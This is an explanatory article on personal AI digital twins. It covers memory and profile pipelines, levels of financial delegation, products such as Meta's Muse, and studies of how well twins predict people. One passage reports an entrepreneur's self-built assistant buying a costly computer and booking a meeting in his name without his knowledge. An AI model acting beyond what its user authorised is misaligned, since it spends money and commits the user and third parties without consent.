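# Personal AI digital twins: assistants that model their users, and the risks of letting them spend and decide

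## What a personal digital twin is and what people hand over to it

A personal digital twin is an AI system that uses data about one person to predict that person's choices or to make choices for them. It consults a stored model of the user, called a profile, which contains facts (she rents, she has two children), preferences (she dislikes debt) and inferences from things she wrote, bought or ignored. Some twins only answer questions in the user's place. Others send emails, compare insurance policies, shop or trade shares, so a mistake in the profile can cost the user money.

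The term "digital twin" comes from engineering. *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for how well language models imitate particular people, traces it to virtual counterparts of physical systems. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a study of twins in paid online crowd work, defines a digital twin as a virtual model that replicates the structure, context and behaviour of its original and keeps updating with data from it. A jet engine's twin, for example, receives temperature and pressure readings from the engine itself. Because no instrument can measure a person's preferences this way, a personal twin has to work from what its user says and does and infer the rest, which makes it a less exact copy than the word "twin" suggests.

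A chatbot with no memory is not a personal digital twin, even if it gives good mortgage advice, because it starts every conversation with no information about the user. A public replica of a celebrity is not one either, at least in the sense that matters for money, because it can copy a voice and manner well for an audience without modelling what the celebrity would do with a pension. Usage is not settled, though. *AI YOU Town* (2026) uses the term "personal digital twins" for characters in a virtual town who befriend other people and hire themselves out to companies at low prices. In its example, one woman's twin serves as a high-school counsellor. An assistant that spends its user's money has a narrower job, because it works for the person it models.

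### Where the idea came from

One origin of the personal digital twin is survey research. Researchers give a language model one person's answers to a long questionnaire, then ask it to answer new questions as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a digital twin this way and calls every such twin a "lossy representation", because no set of answers captures a whole person. The aim is a likeness close enough to be useful. Researchers can also put the new questions to the real person and count how often the twin gets them wrong, which makers of commercial assistants seldom do in public. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports on such comparisons and, as its title suggests, finds that the twins distort the people they model.

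Consumer assistants arrived at something similar through persistent memory, which carries information about the user from one conversation to the next. The profile grows as the user asks for recipes or complains about a landlord, without a questionnaire. *AI YOU Town* lets users enter personal characteristics themselves or have the system infer them from stored conversations and behaviour, and the system keeps revising them in either case.

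Automated investment advisers, or robo-advisers, are older than either. They ask a new customer about goals, time horizon and attitude to losses, and place the money in a portfolio that fits the answers. These profiles are crude, since they consist of a few answers on a form, but a robo-adviser has authority over money. When an assistant whose memory grows by itself is given the same authority, errors in its profile of the user can lose the user money.

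### Ana's $50,000

Ana, an invented user, has $50,000 invested. In January she told her assistant that she was a moderate risk-taker. In June she left her salaried job but didn't restate her preference, so her profile still lists her as "moderate".

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are what their choices suggest they want. If Ana says she is comfortable with risk but sells shares every time the market dips, her choices suggest more caution than her statement does. But choices are hard to interpret. If she left a salaried job, she might have a taste for risk, or she might have been exhausted or had a parent fall ill. An assistant that treats her resignation as evidence about how she wants to invest could use it to justify moving her portfolio toward either more risk or less.

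The word "risk" is also ambiguous. Risk tolerance is how much uncertainty about an outcome a person is willing to accept, while risk capacity is how large a loss their finances can absorb. Suppose her investments fall by 20 percent, or $10,000. In January she could have made that up from her pay over time, but in July she may need that $10,000 for rent. Her tolerance may not have changed, but her capacity has very probably shrunk, unless she has other income that the assistant does not know about.

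This complicates the definition of a good twin. Even a twin that predicts Ana perfectly could leave her in a portfolio that she can no longer afford. If asked in July how she feels about risk, she would say "moderate" again, and the twin would give the same answer.

### Four levels of delegation

Delegation means giving an assistant authority to decide or act, with or without approval of each step. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sorts systems by what the human still does, from an operator who uses AI as a tool to an observer who monitors what it has done. Four levels are enough to describe how much control over their money a person delegates.

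| Level | What the assistant does | What Ana does |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Explains how a bond fund differs from a share fund | Decides whether to change anything, and how |
| Proposes an action | Recommends selling $5,000 of a share fund and buying a bond fund | Places the trade herself, or ignores the idea |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the same trade and places it once she consents | Approves or rejects it |
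| Acts alone within limits | Trades up to $5,000 a month to keep shares at 50 to 60 percent of her money, then reports | Sets the limits beforehand and reads the log afterwards |

At the first three levels, an outdated profile leads to a poor suggestion that Ana has a chance to catch, but at the fourth it leads to a trade. Consent also comes earlier at the fourth level. Mills expects it to become standing and conditional, with the customer setting limits once and the agent no longer needing approval for each transaction. Limits that Ana set in January, while earning a salary, would still authorise trades in July.

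In the review, Mills thinks that few parts of financial services will become entirely autonomous and says it is uncertain whether people will regularly delegate consequential financial decisions.

### What the products do

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States only (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). It is meant to be more proactive and run for longer than a typical chatbot, and users can name it and adjust how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). They message it as they would a friend, in its own app or in WhatsApp.

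According to Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse remembers details that the user mentioned only once. It can turn a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a shopping list, suggest a menu for a dinner party, and recall the guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. Meta also describes it as "reflecting on what matters" to people, which presumably means that it draws inferences as well as storing facts. The user can tell it to forget particular things.

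Muse can open a browser, fill in forms, book travel, send email and negotiate; Meta's examples include selling a car for more and lowering a bill. It keeps working after the user closes the app. Muse asks the user before taking sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, which puts those actions at the third level. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Muse does low-risk tasks without asking. A single product can therefore operate at several levels. The user chooses which apps Muse can access and whether it can send mail or only read it. Each user has a separate virtual machine for their agent and data, and payments can go through Link, Stripe's payment service.

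Nearly all of this is Meta's own description of a month-old product. The company gave no figure in the announcement for how often Muse is right about a person.

Some brokerages go further with investments. Mills notes that Robinhood and Public let American customers connect their own agents to carry out trading strategies based on set criteria. Depending on the criteria, this can amount to the fourth level. Robinhood also lets a customer's agent spend by credit card.

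Bill Nguyen, a 55-year-old entrepreneur who sold several companies to Apple, told Semafor about an assistant he built from several providers' models, which run repeatedly and check one another. "I didn't ask it to help me," he said. "I asked it to be me." He gave it his Slack messages, calendars, call logs, location history, computer change logs, and recordings of his voice. The assistant reported that it could detect from the recordings when he was about to have an idea. It writes his daily agenda, emails people in his name, and uses values he set beforehand to decide on his children's requests for more screen time.

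One morning a high-end desktop computer weighing about 30 pounds arrived at Nguyen's office. He had not ordered it. He assumed that the assistant had, and guessed that he was meant to train a model on it. On another occasion, the assistant set up a meeting with a prominent expert without his knowledge. This put the expert at some risk too, though the expert had delegated nothing to the assistant. The meeting went well, but Nguyen would rather the expert did not find out that the assistant had arranged it.

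Nguyen declines to say what the system costs, except that most people could not afford it, and he says he accepts the possible consequences. The evidence is his own account, and he has an interest in it because his current start-up makes the kind of voice-recognition software the assistant uses, and he had met the reporter to pitch that company. The reporter believed him because his account was so detailed. Even so, the case is a useful example of how far a willing user can go with 2026 models, and of what a twin looks like when its owner has set few limits on it.

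### How many people delegate

Few people give AI ongoing access to help with their finances. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* surveyed 5,026 British consumers in April 2026 and found that 16 percent used AI for at least one personal finance task. Of those users, 72 percent had it summarise or explain information and 61 percent asked it what they should do, but only 14 percent, or about 2 percent of everyone surveyed, gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software.

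Estimates of how many Americans use AI for financial guidance vary widely with the question asked. J.D. Power, a market-research firm, found in July 2025 that 51 percent of consumers had used an AI tool in the previous three months to get "financial advice or information". Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a 2026 Gallup survey in which 18 percent of those who had sought financial guidance in the past year had turned to AI. Since three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, that is roughly one adult in seven. The larger figure is older, so growth in AI use cannot explain the gap. The word "information" probably explains a good part of it, because it covers general questions such as what inflation is.

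People are less willing to use an AI the more authority it has. In the FCA survey, 36 percent said they would use an AI that recommends, 30 percent one that acts with permission each time, and 20 percent one that acts alone on preset instructions or goals. Willingness also varied by task. The shares fell from 46 to 24 percent for managing insurance, and from 24 to 16 percent for moving money between accounts. The products were hypothetical, and people often don't do what they tell a survey they would do.

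### The case for delegating

The simplest argument for handing tasks to a digital twin is that it saves time. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in an August essay quoted by ABC News that a personal agent "will free up time for the things you enjoy". Nguyen says he now tries to save his attention, and hands over whatever does not deserve it. Consumers seem to agree up to a point. The FCA's researchers examined which expected benefits were associated with willingness to use an AI. Saving time ranked first for the two more limited kinds of product but seventh of eight for the autonomous kind, behind feeling less stressed and making fewer mistakes.

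The financial argument is that many people leave their money where it earns little, out of inertia. British savers keep £300 billion in low-interest accounts, by Mills' figures, and 61 percent of adults with at least £10,000 to invest hold three-quarters or more of it in cash. An extra percentage point of interest on that £300 billion would earn them £3 billion a year. An agent could compare rates continuously and switch accounts within limits the customer has set. In Mills' view, the greatest benefit is that good outcomes would stop depending on skill and constant engagement, which tired or badly informed people cannot supply.

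Some of that cash only looks idle, though. Someone who has just lost her salary has good reason to keep money out of the market, but an assistant still working from her January profile might invest it.

Only 9 percent of British consumers receive financial advice in a year. In the United States, cost can deter younger adults from hiring a professional, according to The Korea Times' *Some use AI for financial guidance but few trust it* (2026). In Kemp's figures, among people who sought guidance, 60 percent of the financially "fulfilled" (Gallup's term for those whose finances support the life they want) had used an adviser, compared with 14 percent of the financially stressed. AI use was higher among the stressed, at 21 percent compared with 15 percent of the fulfilled. For someone who would otherwise rely on a web search or a relative, a competent assistant could be an improvement, even if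 a good human adviser would do better.

Those numbers measure the need, not whether agents meet it, and the professionals The Korea Times quotes would keep AI near the bottom of the scale of delegation. Taha Choukhmane of MIT recommends it for explaining terms such as "index fund". Bobbi Rebell, a financial planner, points out that no AI is a fiduciary, an adviser with a legal duty to act in the client's interest, and adds that it is "not asking you all the questions"; in Ana's case, it has not asked whether she still has a job.

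## How an assistant builds a lasting profile of its user

A conversation does not change a language model's weights, the numbers learned during training. To remember its user, an assistant therefore needs other software to record what the user says and give it back to the model later. That software makes several decisions about each remark, and the user doesn't see most of them.

### From a remark to an entry

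In January, while comparing two funds, Ana tells her assistant, "I'd call myself a moderate risk-taker." A program, usually another call to a language model, must decide whether to keep the sentence and turn it into a claim about her. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a test of assistants' memory, gives each claim an identifier, a type (explicit or implicit), a category, the user's own statement and a confidence level. Ana's remark would become an explicit entry with high confidence. If she had instead asked three times in a week whether a 4 percent fall was normal, the program might have written an implicit entry, "worries about losses", with lower confidence.

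The claim also needs a scope and a date. "Moderate" describes how Ana invests, so applying it to her health insurance would be a mistake. It also depended on her earning a salary, which she had no reason to mention, so a program that copies her words faithfully loses that condition. The date is easier to record, and it lets some entries expire. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post on ChatGPT's memory, gives the example of a trip to Singapore planned for July, which becomes a past trip once July is over. A risk preference has no end date, so the date alone doesn't show when it stops being reliable.

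The system then stores the entry, for example in a plain text document or a database. Many systems also compute an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the entry's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so software can search by meaning as well as by keyword.

An assistant has to fit new entries in a user's profile with old ones. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta and two American universities, had models keep a running memory of a user by adding, editing, removing and merging entries. This keeps the profile short, but each update dropped or rephrased about 14 percent of the lines. "Moderate risk-taker" might become "comfortable with some market risk", and the next merge would start from the paraphrase. With the memory capped at 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 83 percent of the facts survived in some form,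 compared with 63 percent at half that size and 91 percent at double.

If Ana mentions in June that she has left her job, the program adds an entry under employment. It may well leave the entry on risk unchanged, because the two do not contradict each other.

In July Ana asks, "Should I move some of my money?" Sending the whole profile with every question is expensive, so the software has to choose which entries to retrieve. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study described below, used nine entries per question. A keyword search would miss Ana's risk entry, which shares no important word with her question. A search by meaning would probably find it but might miss the entry about her job.

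Finally, the software adds the chosen entries and Ana's question to the model's context, the text that the model processes before it answers. The profile affects the advice only at this point. If the context includes the risk entry but not the job entry, the model will answer as if Ana earned a salary.

### How well current systems do this

For their test, Xiao and colleagues took 2,500 long dialogues from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, drafted the memory entries, and human annotators checked them. Real conversations matter because real users often reveal their preferences in passing when asking for something else, whereas invented users tend to state them outright.

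The researchers scored extraction by F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted entries that are right) and recall (the share of right entries that the system found) on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest at 0.67, tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to two decimal places, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest at 0.38. DeepSeek's ranking is somewhat suspect because the same model drafted the reference entries and judged the results. The judge also matched human experts in only 73 percent of extraction cases, so small gaps between models mean little.

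The gap between explicit and implicit information is too large to be explained by errors in the judge's scoring. GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model, found 55 percent of the directly stated facts but 0.3 percent of the implied ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 found 54 and 47 percent. An assistant running on a small model would probably record what Ana calls herself but miss what her questions suggest.

Dedicated memory software, by contrast, stores too much. EverMemOS found 93 percent of the reference entries, but nineteen of every twenty entries it stored matched none of them. Mem0, a commercial product, had the best balance, with an F1 of 0.46. All these systems ran on GPT-4.1-mini, so a stronger model might improve them. On the task of updating an existing memory after a new conversation, the best model without memory software, GPT-5.2, scored 0.78.

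Whether an assistant finds the right entry in a profile depends heavily on the search method. With one relevant entry among 1,000 others, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash found it about 94 to 95 percent of the time. A standard keyword search found it only 21 percent of the time, and a small embedding model 49 percent. Memory products typically rely on these cheaper methods because having a large model read a thousand entries for every question costs too much. The irrelevant entries in the test were random, whereas Ana's real profile would contain many similar entries about money.

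A retrieved memory can still do harm. EverMemOS raised the share of answers that correctly used facts about the user from 41 to 72 percent, but every memory system was worse than the bare model at keeping role-play apart from reality. The best memory system scored 22 percent on this, and the bare model scored 26 percent. If Ana had once played a reckless gambler in a story, her profile might record the gambler's appetite for risk as her own.

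PersonaMem-v3 starts from behaviour instead of conversation, using more than a million social-media events, such as likes, saves and skipped posts, from a 30-day period. The paper calls its 200 subjects real users, but each is a composite resampled from the real activity of about ten people with overlapping interests. GPT-5.5 then invented their careers, messages and chatbot sessions.

The assistant accepts a lasting preference only after collecting 20 points of explicit evidence or 50 points of implicit evidence. An explicit action, such as a like, counts one point, and an implicit one, such as lingering over a post, counts half a point, so 50 implicit points take 100 lingering views. An Instagram user can feasibly reach these thresholds, but if Ana adjusts her investments four times a year, she would need five years to produce 20 explicit actions, so a profile of her risk preference will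 always rest on much thinner evidence than a profile of her taste in videos.

The best configuration, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searching the user's files through the Claude Code agent, scored 53.7 percent overall. GPT-5.5 scored 53.4 percent when it received the user's entire history and 49.4 percent when it worked from a memory it had written itself. The memory required about 5,300 tokens per question instead of 417,000, a reduction of nearly 99 percent. On personalised chatbot answers, the memory scored higher than the full history, at 57.7 percent compared with 46.6.

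Systems did worst at warning users about mistakes without being asked, and no configuration scored above 12.5 percent. In one example, the user asks about a train to Newark, but their calendar shows a flight from New York's JFK airport. Ana's assistant needs much the same skill in July, when her question about investments conflicts with something she mentioned about her job.

Users do not always prefer answers that draw on their memories, even when retrieval works. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with their memories and one without. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memories in 39 percent of comparisons and the one without in 42 percent, with the rest tied. When the instructions encouraged the model to use personal context wherever possible, those shares were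 35 and 49 percent. The study used pairs in which memory had made a large difference, so the shares do not describe everyday conversations, but they are evidence against the assumption that more personal answers are better.

### Three ways to hold a profile

The pipeline above produces text, which Ana can read and rewrite. The model that reads the text has a lot of room to interpret it, since "moderate" could mean 40 percent in shares or 70. How well the text works also depends on which model wrote it. In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were better at leaving out unwelcome personal details when they worked from GPT-5.5's notes on a user than from Gemini's.

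A second method is to fit a preference model to the user's choices. The model assigns a score to each option, or weights to features such as safety and cost, and predicts that the user will tend to pick the option with the higher total. Ana could inspect such a model if its features had names she understood. A product might let her correct it by changing a weight or deleting a choice she regrets, but she could not do so by rewriting a sentence.

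The third way is to tune a model's weights on one person's data. Xiao and colleagues list several research methods for doing this, which typically train a small set of weights on the user's patterns and leave most of the model unchanged. No single weight represents "moderate", so Ana could only question the model and guess what it had learned. The provider can delete her weights if they are stored in a separate file, but reliably removing one remark requires training again without it.

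| Profile held as | What Ana can inspect | How she can correct it | What she can delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Every entry the product shows her | Rewrite the entry | Single entries, and the chats behind them |
| Preference model | Scores and weights, if the features have clear names | Change a weight, if the product allows it, or make new choices | Past choices, after which the provider refits the model |
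| Tuned weights | Only the model's behaviour | Supply new examples for further training | The whole set; one remark only by retraining |

A product can combine these. A remark can also end up in the weights of a model shared by many users, where Ana has no file of her own to delete. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off.

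### Learning from choices

The standard way to fit a preference model to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a utility u, a number for how much the person values it, and turns the difference between two utilities into a probability:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(u(A) - u(B))))

If the utilities are equal, the probability is one half. The further u(A) rises above u(B), the closer it comes to 1.

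Suppose Ana chooses ten times between a cautious fund, A, and a riskier fund, B, and picks A seven times. The best-fitting difference in utility is the logarithm of her odds of picking A, ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Putting that back into the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(-0.85)) = 1/(1 + 0.43), or 0.70, which matches her record. Only the difference matters, so utilities of 0.85 and 0 fit as well as 5.85 and 5.

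The method becomes useful when it predicts a choice Ana has never faced. If she also picks B over a still riskier fund, C, six times out of ten, then u(B) - u(C) is ln(6/4), or about 0.41. Adding the two differences shows that u(A) - u(C) is about 1.25, so the model predicts she would choose A over C 78 percent of the time. The prediction assumes that all her choices reflect a single scale of value.

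Ten choices are weak evidence, because someone with no preference would still pick A at least seven times out of ten about 17 percent of the time. People are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and chose the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one answer "much better", the figure was 74 percent. No model can predict a person's choices more reliably than the person makes them, though choices between funds may be steadier than choices between chatbot answers.

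### The same choices for different reasons

Even a perfect record of Ana's choices would not show why she made them. Suppose fund A was always cautious and let her withdraw money for free, while fund B was always risky and charged a fee for withdrawals. Let s be the value she puts on safety and w the value she puts on free withdrawal. The difference in utility between the funds is then s + w, and her choices show only that this sum is 0.85. She may hate losses and not care about fees (s = 0.85, w = 0), or she may not mind losses but need to withdraw money for rent (s = 0, w = 0.85).

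Both explanations fit her history equally well, and a thousand more choices between A and B would not show which is right. They predict different choices when she compares a cautious fund that has a withdrawal fee with a risky fund that has none. The difference is now s - w. Ana picks the cautious fund 70 percent of the time if she hates losses, but 30 percent of the time if she needs cash. An assistant that has settled on the wrong motive will recommend the wrong fund, even though it predicted all her earlier choices as well as possible.

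She might also, for example, believe that share prices are about to fall, which is an opinion about the market and not a preference. To tell these motives apart, an assistant has to ask her or offer her choices in which they conflict.

Jiang and colleagues face the same difficulty with skipped posts, since a person may skip a post out of dislike, distraction or haste. Their pipeline writes up to three interpretations of an event and keeps those that later events support. Repetition filters out accidents well, but it cannot separate two motives that always produce the same action. They also asked systems to recommend posts that served a user's hidden motivation, and the best score was 24 percent. This low score is hard to interpret because a language model had inferred nearly all those motivations from hashtags.

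### What ChatGPT and Claude let users control

When ChatGPT first gained memory in April 2024, it wrote a list of notes during conversations, usually after a strong cue such as "remember". A year later OpenAI added what it calls dreaming, a background process that draws information from many past chats without being told to remember anything. The version that began rolling out in June 2026 builds the memory mainly this way and revises it over time. OpenAI reports improvements on its own tests of recall, following preferences and staying current.

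Users can view a memory summary and correct it by typing into it. According to OpenAI, the summary is high-level and may leave things out. A Sources panel under an answer can show which chat, file or email contributed to the answer, but the panel may also be incomplete. So Ana can check whether "moderate" appears in the summary, but if it doesn't, ChatGPT may still be using it.

Removing a fact takes more work than correcting one. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" reduces later references but leaves the source in place. To remove a saved memory fully, the user has to delete both the memory and the chat where it first appeared, then any other copies in files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Turning memory off does not delete old chats, and ChatGPT may use them again if the user turns it back on.

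Anthropic's Claude now saves memories by topic during the conversation, whereas its older system wrote a summary every 24 hours. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reports that the company announced the topic-by-topic view on 25 August 2026. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that users can open, edit or delete a topic in the settings. They can also pause memory, erase all of it, or switch it off for a single chat before sending the first message. As with ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it.

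By default, Claude does not store information about sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics, though users can allow it to. It never saves financial account numbers, even if users ask it to.

The two companies treat conversations about money differently. OpenAI says ChatGPT has separate "financial memories", where users who have connected their accounts can add facts the accounts don't show, such as a loan from their parents or a minimum balance they want to keep. Anthropic designed Claude to save nothing from a chat once it has used the customer's linked financial accounts there, and not to search that chat later. This protects Ana's privacy but could also leave her profile outdated. If she called herself a moderate risk-taker in an ordinary chat in January, then mentioned leaving her job in a June chat where Claude was looking at her accounts, the January remark could enter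 its memory, but the June one should not.

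## How closely a twin's answers match the person's

Suppose Ana's assistant predicts that she would keep her shares if they fell by 20 percent. Researchers can check such predictions by comparing a twin's answers with the person's, but a twin can do well on one measure and be nearly useless on another.

### Three ways to score a twin

The simplest measure is accuracy per answer. For multiple-choice questions, this is usually the share of questions on which the twin picks the same option as the person. For rating scales, researchers often measure closeness instead. They divide the average gap between the two answers by the width of the scale and subtract the result from 1. A scale from 1 to 7 is six points wide, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 - 1/6, or about 0.83.

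People often give similar answers, so a twin can score well by guessing what most people would say. For example, Ana and four other users might rate, from 1 to 7, how comfortable they would be keeping their shares through a 20 percent fall.

| Who answers | Answers for the five users | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The users themselves | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Twins that all give the average answer | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.80 | 0 |
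| Twins that add two points to the right answer | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0.67 | 1 |

The twins that all answer 3 have an accuracy of 0.80, yet they cannot tell the most nervous user from the calmest. Correlation across people exposes this. It measures whether the users who give higher answers also have twins that give higher answers, with 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no relationship. (Strictly, it has no value when the twins' answers never vary, but researchers can count it as 0.)

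Correlation has the opposite weakness. The twins that add two points rank the five users perfectly but would still take too much risk for every one of them. A good ranking may be enough for a market researcher who wants to know which customers are the most cautious, but an assistant that invests for Ana needs to get her own level of risk right.

A third measure, relative accuracy, allows for people contradicting themselves. Researchers ask everyone the same questions again, typically weeks later, and divide the twin's accuracy by the person's consistency. If a twin matches 60 percent of Ana's answers and she repeats 80 percent of them, its relative accuracy is 75 percent. However, the ratio doesn't show how many of those answers a guess based on the average person would also have matched. It also rises when people answer less consistently, even if the twin hasn't improved.

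### The Columbia-led study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, measured both accuracy and correlation in an unusually broad test. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. They built the twins by giving each person's answers to GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, and invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects from privacy and politics to luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. In all, 1,784 people took part. The researchers registered the studies and their 164 outcomes in advance, so they could not choose flattering outcomes afterwards.

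| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers from the person | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers barely improved accuracy. The difference between 0.748 and 0.746 is small enough to be chance, and 88 percent of the twins' improvement over random answers required no personal data. Correlation improved more, but 0.197 is weak. If answers follow a bell curve, twins with that correlation would correctly order two randomly chosen people about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

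A better model did not solve the problem. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 they had fine-tuned (trained further) on the dataset. The best correlation, 0.232, came from the ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero.

Part of the difficulty may be that 500 answers contain limited information about how a person will respond to something new. The researchers trained XGBoost, a standard statistical learning method, on other participants' answers to each new question. Even with 650 people to learn from, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins did respectably by that standard. They had no human answers to the new question, but they matched the correlation of an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people.

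The researchers also found five systematic distortions. The twins showed too little individuality, with answers that varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They relied on stereotypes, giving answers closer to those of twins built from demographics alone than to those of the people they represented. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. They had ideological leanings, such as expressing more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than the humans did. They were also too rational, tending to know the right answer when people did not and to choose the option a textbook would recommend.

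Twins' excessive rationality probably matters most in financial decisions. One of the studies tested people's knowledge of fees and surcharges, and the twins tended to show perfect knowledge. Such a twin might predict that Ana compares charges before she buys a fund and stays calm when the market falls, although she may do neither. The extra knowledge is useful for advising her, and Peng and colleagues think twins may be more promising as well-informed advisers than as copies. But if the twin has to estimate how large a loss she could watch without selling, its estimate will be too high.

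The other distortions can also cost money. Twins show too little individuality, so an unusually cautious investor's twin will answer more like an average investor. They are less accurate for people on low incomes, so they make more mistakes for those who can least afford them. A twin whose answers favor technology more than its user's do might overestimate how willing she is to leave a decision to software.

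### Why other studies report better results

The original Twin-2K-500 paper reported an accuracy of 72 percent and a relative accuracy of 88 percent. The later study by Peng and colleagues reported a slightly higher accuracy, 74.8 percent, but its results seem much less encouraging because it added comparisons with demographic and generic twins. These showed how little of the accuracy depended on knowing the person. The original paper also found that the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects seen in humans.

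*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that personal data can help. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. Participants then completed surveys and played economic games for real money, and repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. The first version of the paper reported a relative accuracy of 85 percent on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The revised version uses a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

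The new twins, built from both the interview and other survey answers, matched people's answers on 72.8 percent of the General Social Survey questions. Twins built from demographics matched 60.4 percent, and people matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time. Dividing the new twins' score by people's own consistency gives a relative accuracy of 92 percent. But choosing the sample's most common answer for everybody matched 59.3 percent, a relative accuracy of 75 percent. It is more informative to measure the twins against that baseline. They covered two-thirds of the distance between it and people's own consistency, which is a real gain and far larger than the one in the Columbia-led study.

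The kind of question explains some of the difference. Park and colleagues removed questions that duplicated one another, but people's survey answers about politics or religion still help predict their other answers on those subjects. The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten scored questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about newly designed situations that had less in common with the original questionnaire. A model can also do better on familiar tests because it has read about them. In the Columbia-led study, twins showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a classic experiment but not in a new one.

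The two teams also calculated correlation differently. According to Peng and colleagues, the 2024 study calculated it across all the questions one person answered, while their own study calculated it across all the people who answered one question. The first method usually gives a higher number. If nearly everyone likes holidays and dislikes bank charges, a twin with no personal data can get a high correlation for each user by reproducing that pattern.

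The newer model's contribution to the gain is harder to determine, because nobody has yet run Claude Opus 5.5 on the Columbia-led study's 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues did test for several of the same distortions. As in the earlier study, twins built from demographics agreed more with a generic twin than with the person. Twins that also had the interview and survey answers matched the person 73 percent of the time and the generic twin 64 percent. So twins need not be too generic, at least on social attitudes.

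The improvement disappeared in the five games involving money, which asked participants, for example, how much of a sum they would share with a stranger or contribute to a common pool. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins given the extra information missed people's choices by an average of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for demographic twins and 0.28 for guessing the average choice for everyone. When people played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The extra information did not make the twins any less rational, and a two-hour interview evidently revealed little about how someone would divide money.

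A fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, shows again why average error is a poor guide. It was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions and scored 75.2 percent on the General Social Survey, the best of any model in the study. Its average error in the games was 0.24, also better than the other twins, but it achieved this by making nearly the same choice for everyone.

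These games involve generosity and trust, so they do not directly test investing. Three of the researchers also co-founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. The researchers designed the study and collected the data before the company existed but revised the paper afterwards.

### What the 2026 studies add

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) repeated the Twin-2K-500 tests with six other models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma 4, Qwen 2.5 Max and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Average accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 percent, close to the original figure. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no higher than a random baseline could plausibly produce. Correlations across each person's answers were consistently higher, which supports the explanation for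 the gap between the two earlier studies.

The models also failed to reproduce several mistakes that matter to investors. People in the human data tended to persist with something because they had already paid for it, which is called the sunk-cost effect. Five of the six models showed the opposite tendency. None of the three DeepSeek models reproduced the framing effect, in which people accept different risks depending on whether a choice is described in terms of gains or losses. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 human effects, the most of any model, while Gemma 4 reproduced 5. A twin without these tendencies may make better choices than its user, but it will be poor at predicting when she would refuse to sell a losing investment.

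More data about a person helps mainly when it concerns the subject of the question. In another experiment, Zhang and Ma predicted personality answers almost as well from a small set of closely related information as from everything they had. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) helps explain why. It analyses how people in Twin-2K-500 differ from the average answer to each question, and separates lasting differences from noise. Nearly all of the lasting difference is specific to the question. Someone may be cautious about investments, for instance, but not about travel. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent of this question-specific difference, whereas GPT-4.1-mini, which did not have that answer, recovered 10 percent. Asking Ana directly about a possible loss is therefore likely to be more useful than inferring her answer from hundreds of remarks on other subjects.

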